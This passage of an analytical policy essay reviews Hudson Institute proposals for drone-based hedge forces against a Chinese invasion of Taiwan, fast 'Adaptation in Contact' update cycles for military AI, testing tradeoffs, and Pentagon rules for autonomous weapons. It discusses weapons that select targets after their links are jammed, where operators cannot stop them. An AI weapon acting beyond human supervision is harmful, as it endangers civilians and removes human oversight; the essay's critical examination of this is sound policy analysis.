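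Without extra money, the budget-neutral force cut the Chinese total by 175 lifts, nearly three-quarters of the reduction the balanced force achieved with $100 billion. If the model is roughly right, how the Air Force divides its money matters more than how much it gets. But the budget-neutral force still lost 13 percent of a smaller fleet, which would leave fewer aircraft for a long war or another region.

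The second force missed its goal by only 19 lifts out of 341, so correcting a modest error in the model could turn its failure into a success. It also had too few tankers to refuel more than 51 percent of the flights that needed it, compared with 80 percent under the current plan, while the balanced force had more refueling capacity than it needed. Part of the second force's failure therefore comes from buying more aircraft than the tankers could support and parking them where Chinese missiles could destroy them.

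As in the 2020 wargames, the comparison changes many things at once. A better test of the Edge Force would give the rival plan the same shelters and tankers and leave out only the trucks and balloons. Walton and Patt attribute the largest gains to the Edge Force, more bombers, stronger airfields, and jamming and deception of China's sensors and networks. They call jamming and deception critical but do not describe their role in detail, so an outside reader cannot judge how much of the success depends on them.

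The center's own people did most of this work. Two Hudson colleagues, Sean Maxfield and Oscar Thornton, developed the scenarios and the scripts for analyzing the results, and Clark guided the project. The figures may still be right, but the people who proposed the design also set the conditions in which it won. The gap between 380 lifts and 139 is wide enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal, but it might not remain if the analysis is wrong about whether the launchers are in place or can keep firing.

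One such assumption is that allies would let American units fight from their territory. Every force in the simulation used 40 airfields across the Pacific and the continental United States. If Japan or the Philippines refused permission, all four forces would suffer, but the Edge Force would lose the positions its design depends on. Its advantage also comes partly from surprise, because Walton and Patt plan for an invasion at short notice, when few aircraft could reach the region in time. With several weeks of warning, and leaders willing to act on it, a conventional force could bring more aircraft forward, which might narrow the gap.

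In the Twelve-Day War of 2025, Israel hunted down Iranian launchers with spies, special forces and aircraft, and Walton and Patt accept that China may be at least as good at this. They propose to keep the launchers moving, use many decoys, protect the trucks with short-range air defenses and accept large losses. The launchers need to last only long enough to spoil the landing. The plan is reasonable if most of them survive the first hours, when China would attack them hardest.

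China could also find ways to defeat the drones. Walton and Patt would delay this by revealing little about them in peacetime and by fielding new versions and tactics faster than the PLA can respond. But a weapon that Chinese leaders have never heard of cannot deter them, so the Pentagon would have to reveal enough to worry them while hiding enough to keep the drones useful. Striking that balance requires a judgment about how Chinese leaders think, which a simulation of shiploads cannot test.

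### Drones on Taiwan itself

Pettyjohn and Campbell favor the weapons but question who should own them. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" to gain time for other forces. Unless American troops are already on Taiwan, their drones have to come from farther away, so they are more expensive and there are fewer of them. Taiwanese soldiers could launch small, cheap drones from the shore.

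Their plan assumes that Taiwan may have to fight alone. The defense begins about 80 kilometers out, where long-range air, sea and undersea drones damage ships and make them use up interceptors. Between 40 and 5 kilometers out, sea mines slow the landing craft and steer them into the path of one-way attack drones. Short-range drones cover the last 5 kilometers and the beaches. Air defenses, including drones that hunt other drones, would have to keep Chinese aircraft from controlling the sky.

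Geography supports their case. By one estimate they cite, China's navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, while the Allies landed more than 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. Chinese ships would have to cross repeatedly, and each crossing would give the defenders another chance to attack. The point about cost applies less to Walton and Patt's Shahed-type drones, which combine long range with a low assumed price. But these drones are slow and need outside help to find the fleet, while a crew on the beach can see it.

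Taiwan would struggle to carry this out. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that its drone makers have high costs because they must avoid Chinese parts, that training is insufficient, and that the armed forces have no clear theory of how drones would help them win. However, Taipei Times (2026) reported that the government has proposed a special budget of about US$40 billion that would include more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,000 uncrewed boats.

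The two approaches are more compatible than either side's emphasis suggests. Taiwan's drones could cover the beaches while American launchers and bombers attack ships farther out. Both are most useful against a landing, but Beijing could instead impose a blockade or seize an outlying island, which the Taipei Times article also describes. Minefields along the main coast would do little against ships that stay well offshore, and using drones against a blockade might mean firing the first shot.

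### What the Pentagon has taken up

*Righting the Ship*, which Clark and colleagues published in November 2026, applies the argument to the whole Navy. Eleven months earlier, in Sea Power, Clark had called for a fleet of both large and small ships. It would include new cruisers, each carrying more than 130 missiles and likely costing over $5 billion, because defending against drones and missiles strains today's destroyers. Small missile corvettes would replace the Constellation frigate, whose estimated price had risen from under $800 million to at least $1.4 billion. The Navy could buy at least two corvettes for each frigate.

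Clark expects hedge forces to help pay for this. If drones slow an invasion, the Navy needs less firepower from crewed ships and aircraft and can buy fewer of them or delay the next generation. The word "hedge" is a little misleading here, because a hedge is usually something extra in case the main plan fails, while this plan would shrink the main force on the assumption that the hedge works. It would be safer to cut crewed ships only after the drones had performed well in realistic exercises.

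The idea has made progress in Washington. The Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, argued for hedge forces when he took office, and the Navy's plan of May 2026 includes both a hedge strategy and a new battleship. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, argues in *The Golden Fleet on Paper* (2026) that the two cannot be reconciled: "The battleship is a political program. The hedge strategy is a warfighting program." The Navy's plan also confirmed the end of the Constellation, as Clark had wanted, but replaced it with another frigate, the FF(X), instead of a corvette.

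How much of the hedge strategy is carried out will depend on funding. CSIS's *What Can Trump’s Budget Buy the Navy?* lists hedge forces as one of six uses competing for funds, alongside ships, munitions, maintenance, nuclear deterrence and shipyards. In September 2026 a leader of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, was still urging the Navy to "start killing manned programs" (Seck 2026, *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says*).

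An earlier Pentagon program, Replicator, was announced in 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years. Clark and Patt want large numbers too, but buying drones is only part of creating a hedge force, which also needs its own commanders, a base near Taiwan and a specific job.

The Air Force has adopted more of the proposal's outline than its contents. Its One Force design already included units that fight under constant attack close to China, but Walton and Patt wrote in February 2026 that the Edge Force did not yet exist. The Pentagon had proposed canceling the E-7A, a new radar plane, and relying on Navy aircraft until satellites could take over. Walton and Patt think balloons could fill some of that gap, but they also want radar planes and satellites because a balloon may detect its targets only a fraction of the time.

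## Updating military AI quickly and keeping it reliable

A drone that surprises the PLA in its first attack may be easy to jam a month later, so the hedge forces would need frequent updates. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark and colleagues propose producing these updates through a repeating cycle they call Adaptation in Contact. Engineers use data from an encounter with an opponent to change software, tactics or equipment, testers check the change, and the force receives it before the opponent can react.

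Their main example is Ukraine's naval drones. During an attack, a boat sends back telemetry, such as its position, speed and signal strength, which operators and engineers use to improve the hull, payload or autonomy of the next boats. When Russian helicopters began hunting the boats, for instance, Ukrainian engineers fitted some with anti-aircraft missiles. By repeating this process, a small force was able to destroy Russian ships even inside defended ports, without any single "wonder weapon".

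This is good evidence that learning can make up for a lack of warships, but the faster learner does not necessarily win the war. On From the Crows' Nest, Clark said the Russians had since begun to adapt too, which helps explain the stalemate. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026) describes 2024 as a year of inconclusive counterattacks and minimal territorial gains despite enormous losses. Clark and colleagues still claim that a force that adapts faster can "decisively defeat" one with superior firepower, and that their report demonstrates this analytically. Their executive summary gives the result without the model's assumptions or figures. The assumptions matter because the model will end in a decisive victory if each round adds to the leader's advantage, but may end in a stalemate like Ukraine's if the opponent catches up.

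### From faster decisions to faster learning

In 2020 and 2021, Clark and Patt mainly wanted commanders to decide faster than the enemy during a battle. By 2026 they cared more about what an armed force learns between battles. Clark and colleagues write that a brilliant decision helps one unit for a moment, but an enemy countermeasure can then undo it. They expect a more durable advantage from an organization that can keep producing changes. They also think AI will achieve little if the Pentagon cannot field what the AI suggests, because it then "thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks".

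An earlier Hudson Institute paper had already proposed that the Pentagon use operational experiments to develop its networks and methods of command together. The new report applies a similar idea to weapons and tactics, and puts much more weight on how the opponent responds.

Clark and colleagues expect cloud computing and AI to follow the same pattern as the railroads. By the late nineteenth century every major European power had railroads and telegraph lines, but only Prussia built the organizations to exploit them in war. Cloud computing and AI are available worldwide, and Clark and colleagues say the first military to organize around them could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage". However, other powers copied Prussia's general staff and mobilization timetables, and by 1914 Germany's advantage had shrunk.

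### Three barriers and the digital rails

Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that America's gap in military AI is institutional, not technological. Clark and colleagues make much the same diagnosis and name three barriers. The people who fight are too far from the people who equip them, military operations are separated from intelligence, and officials have to budget for needs they predicted years earlier. Classification reviews add weeks to a change, moving money adds months, and formal approvals add years.

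On From the Crows' Nest, Clark discussed ways around each barrier. Buyers would start with a problem that commanders have today and compare the available solutions, instead of spending years defining requirements. Intelligence agencies would send signals picked up on the battlefield straight to engineers, using software to remove details that might expose a source. Managers could move money among related programs without returning to Congress, because the normal budget runs about three years behind the need.

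These barriers are also useful. Clark acknowledged that the slow purchasing process exists to prevent fraud, waste and bad choices, and that the wall around intelligence was meant to keep it from becoming militarized. A manager who can move money within a week could waste it just as quickly, so Congress would need good records of what each change achieved.

In a March 2022 Hudson Institute newsletter, the center also called for funding support agencies to build tools that connect the military services' systems, such as DARPA's STITCHES, which translates between incompatible systems. The Hudson Institute's *Achieving Adaptable Scale* (2025) discussed buying capabilities as a service, such as paying a company for hours of surveillance instead of buying the drones. Hudson presented this as only a partial answer to rigid budgets.

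Clark would go further and let contractors own and operate some of the equipment that changes constantly, because ordinary training and supply could not keep up with it. Hearn and Scally, two Army officers, found this problem in two quickly fielded Army programs, where the hardware had outpaced formal guidance and left units to rely on their own interim tactics. But under Clark's proposal, commanders would depend on contractors running equipment close to the fighting. The proposal would also bring more business to the kinds of companies the center has ties with.

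The proposed "digital rails" are the shared infrastructure for the whole cycle. If an American drone boat encountered an unfamiliar Chinese jammer, an intelligence pipeline would carry a recording of the signal to engineers, who would write software to filter it out. A simulation would then test the software against many variations of the jammer, and a secure channel would send the approved version to the other boats within hours.

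Clark and colleagues propose separate update cycles for different missions, with a few common services, because under one central system every mission would move at the pace of the slowest. Software against drone jamming might change every week, for example, while software for missile defense changed a few times a year. But separately updated units still have to work together. A new data format on the boats could cut them off from the launchers they are supposed to guide, even if each passed its own tests.

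The update cycle also depends on communications that the center's earlier work assumed China would jam. A jammed boat cannot receive an update, and if it sinks, it may never send back data showing why it failed. The cycle would work best in pauses between attacks. In the opening days of an invasion, engineers might have plenty of data from surviving boats but very little from those that were lost.

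### What the Pentagon has changed

In Defense One, Clark welcomed the Pentagon's recent reforms as a recognition that "adaptability trumps performance". At the Hudson Institute's June 2026 event, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said his office now gives companies a two-page description of a problem instead of a long list of requirements. He also said that 1.5 million people in the department used its general AI service, up from 80,000 the previous December. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September.

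This is progress on writing software and starting programs, but the cycle also depends on testing. Clark warned on From the Crows' Nest in April that new ideas would go unused until somebody could test them at a range. He said the center was working with the department on investments in digital infrastructure, and cited its work on Project Maven, an AI program whose main software comes from Crone's employer, Palantir.

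Joe Kochan, who runs an industry consortium for radio technology, gave the Hudson Institute audience two examples of how uneven the changes have been. In one, a unit straps a Starlink terminal to a vehicle and accomplishes its mission, and officials panic because it has bypassed their cybersecurity rules. In the other, a government office trying to comply with such rules had installed a language model that stripped the attachments from emails to Kochan without the senders realizing it. The lost attachments were a minor problem, but a fast update can introduce this kind of failure without anybody noticing.

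Critics of Western militaries also doubt that infrastructure is the main problem. The Lowy Institute's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions* describes how the US Air Force lost an E-3 radar plane parked in the open at a Saudi base in March 2026, after years of warnings about the threat. The Australian Naval Institute's *The military learning deficit in the West* cites the historian Williamson Murray's view that culture may matter most to military effectiveness. Clark and colleagues ask for "infrastructure, not exhortation", but the E-3 loss fits their argument poorly because the Air Force already had the information it needed to protect the plane. Better data pipelines would help more with problems that people are trying to solve but do not fully understand, such as a new jammer.

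### When a test is worth the wait

Clark and colleagues want to send out only validated changes. They want to automate the testing and do more of it in simulation.

Suppose the PLA needs eight weeks to counter each change to America's drone boats, and American engineers need two weeks to respond with a new change. The United States then leads for 8 of every 10 weeks. If testing adds three weeks to each response, the United States leads for 8 of every 13 weeks.

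Now suppose the engineers skip the tests and a third of their updates fail, but each failure adds only a two-week retry. They need one and a half attempts on average, or three weeks, so the United States leads for 8 of every 11 weeks.

| Invented case | Average weeks to answer | Share of time the US leads |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, and every update works | 2 | 80% |
| Three weeks of tests, and every update works | 5 | 62% |
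| No tests, and a third of updates fail | 3 | 73% |
| Three days of simulated tests, and every update works | 2.4 | 77% |

Skipping the tests is faster on average here than testing for three weeks, as long as fewer than 60 percent of untested updates fail. The length of the delay after each failure matters more than the failure rate. If a third of untested updates fail, testing becomes the better choice once each failure causes a delay of more than six weeks, which could easily happen if the Navy had to replace lost boats. If one failure could lose the entire force, the average delay is no guide, because at that failure rate the chance of sending out three untested updates without a failure is only about 30 percent.

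Simulated testing performs best among the realistic options, provided that three days of simulation catch as many faults as three weeks of ordinary tests. The center's case for updating military AI quickly while keeping it reliable depends largely on that condition.

At the June Hudson Institute event, the center's David Byrd suggested matching the amount of testing to where a weapon will be used. He wouldn't want a destroyer to carry a missile engineered quickly with AI, but he might try one on an autonomous speedboat. This rule is sensible for protecting American crews and equipment, but it is not enough for a weapon that chooses its own targets. A cheap boat that misidentifies a ferry as a troop transport can kill hundreds of people.

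### What a simulation can miss

Some faults are easy to find in simulation. Engineers can play a recorded jamming signal to a receiver thousands of times and measure how often a new filter works. It is much harder to simulate what a Chinese captain will do after discovering that the jammer no longer works.

The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, argues that military models rest on a "base of sand" because their designers have so little data on how combat works. It says that no model has been shown to reproduce a real battle. Jonathan Alt and two colleagues published a partial rebuttal in 2018, as The Dupuy Institute acknowledged. The criticism applies better to models of whole campaigns than to tests of a single radio, but Clark wants to use simulation for both, including for new combinations of forces.

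The simulated enemy also has to adapt. According to DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), the Pentagon testing office's page on a DARPA project, the people who play the enemy in Army war games rely on long-established tactics. An update that beats those tactics may fail against an enemy that has spent a month studying the update.

Simulations may not settle what caused a real failure. Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin told the Hudson Institute audience about a fault during combat in the Red Sea. One defense organization used its simulation to explain the fault, the two developers ran their own, and an independent auditor and the regional command's operations staff each reached a different conclusion. Venditti wanted everyone to use common simulation standards. That would make the results easier to compare, but if the simulations shared a wrong assumption, everyone might agree on the wrong cause.

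Clark proposes putting instruments on deployed units and making those units part of the test program. Engineers could then compare the simulation's predictions with what happened at sea and correct the simulation. This is the best safeguard in the proposal, though it finds some faults only after sailors are using the software.

### False data and peacetime probes

In peacetime, much of the data would have to come from encounters with Chinese forces. On From the Crows' Nest, Clark said the United States should be "forcing interactions" instead of waiting for them. It could also use feints, showing equipment or behavior to the PLA that it would not use in combat, to lead China to prepare for the wrong things.

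China can do the same to the United States. Armed forces commonly keep some radar and jamming modes hidden for wartime. If the PLA used only a weak jammer around American boats for a year, engineers would have a large, consistent but misleading set of data, and the boats would pass their tests. Faster updates would not help, since each one would fit the boats more closely to the wrong threat. Engineers could reduce the danger by keeping several versions of the software, testing against jammers that China could plausibly build, and giving less weight to anything the PLA seemed willing to reveal.

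An enemy might also attack the update channel. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed coding errors, cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure. A channel that can reach every boat within hours could spread a corrupted update just as quickly. Sending each update to a few boats first would help contain the damage, as would the separate cycles that Clark and colleagues want for other reasons.

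The probes, which Clark and Patt had already proposed in 2023, carry a different risk. Clark and colleagues now describe deterrence as "a measurable control problem", but Chinese leaders may not react to the same move in roughly the same way each time, as that description requires. They might ignore a burst of jamming in March but see the same jamming in October as the start of an attack if it came two days after a collision at sea.

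Clark pointed out that many of these encounters take place in cyberspace or the radio spectrum and do no physical damage. That lowers the risk, but a destroyer's crew whose radar suddenly stops working may have only minutes to decide what it means. Clark also noted that China's own shows of force let the Americans observe how its systems work. Collecting more information from those encounters would be a safer way to start than provoking new ones, although China would then choose what the Americans saw.

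### The rules for autonomous weapons

Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explained that every weapon needs extensive testing and that senior officials must also review autonomous ones before development. The 2023 edition of the directive also calls for new tests after changes to a weapon, with automated tools where feasible, which is close to what the center wants.

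The directive lacks specific protocols for testing AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual reviews are a large change for a policy that had gone more than three years without one, but Clark and colleagues want some software to change within weeks. To allow that, the rules would have to specify which updates need a new senior review and which need only an automated test.

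Updating military AI quickly while keeping it reliable is hard because a software change can turn a weapon into a different kind of weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A small update, or just a new instruction to crews, could remove the human step. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would suit the center's ideas well, since the forces it envisions would keep recombining sensors and launchers that testers had approved separately.

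A Senate panel has proposed stricter requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These records would help engineers learn from each attack. But it would be hard to guarantee that operators could stop the center's anti-ship drones, which are supposed to search for targets on their own after China has jammed their links.

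People may also struggle to supervise weapons whose links still work. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Michael told the Hudson Institute audience in June that people draw up target lists independently of AI, and that AI helps with tasks such as timing a strike. But he said that in a major conflict in the Taiwan Strait "we'd be using it much differently", and that the Pentagon knew how to take much more risk if it had to. The most important uses of AI in such a war would then have the shortest record of safe operation, unless the Pentagon had already tried them in realistic exercises.
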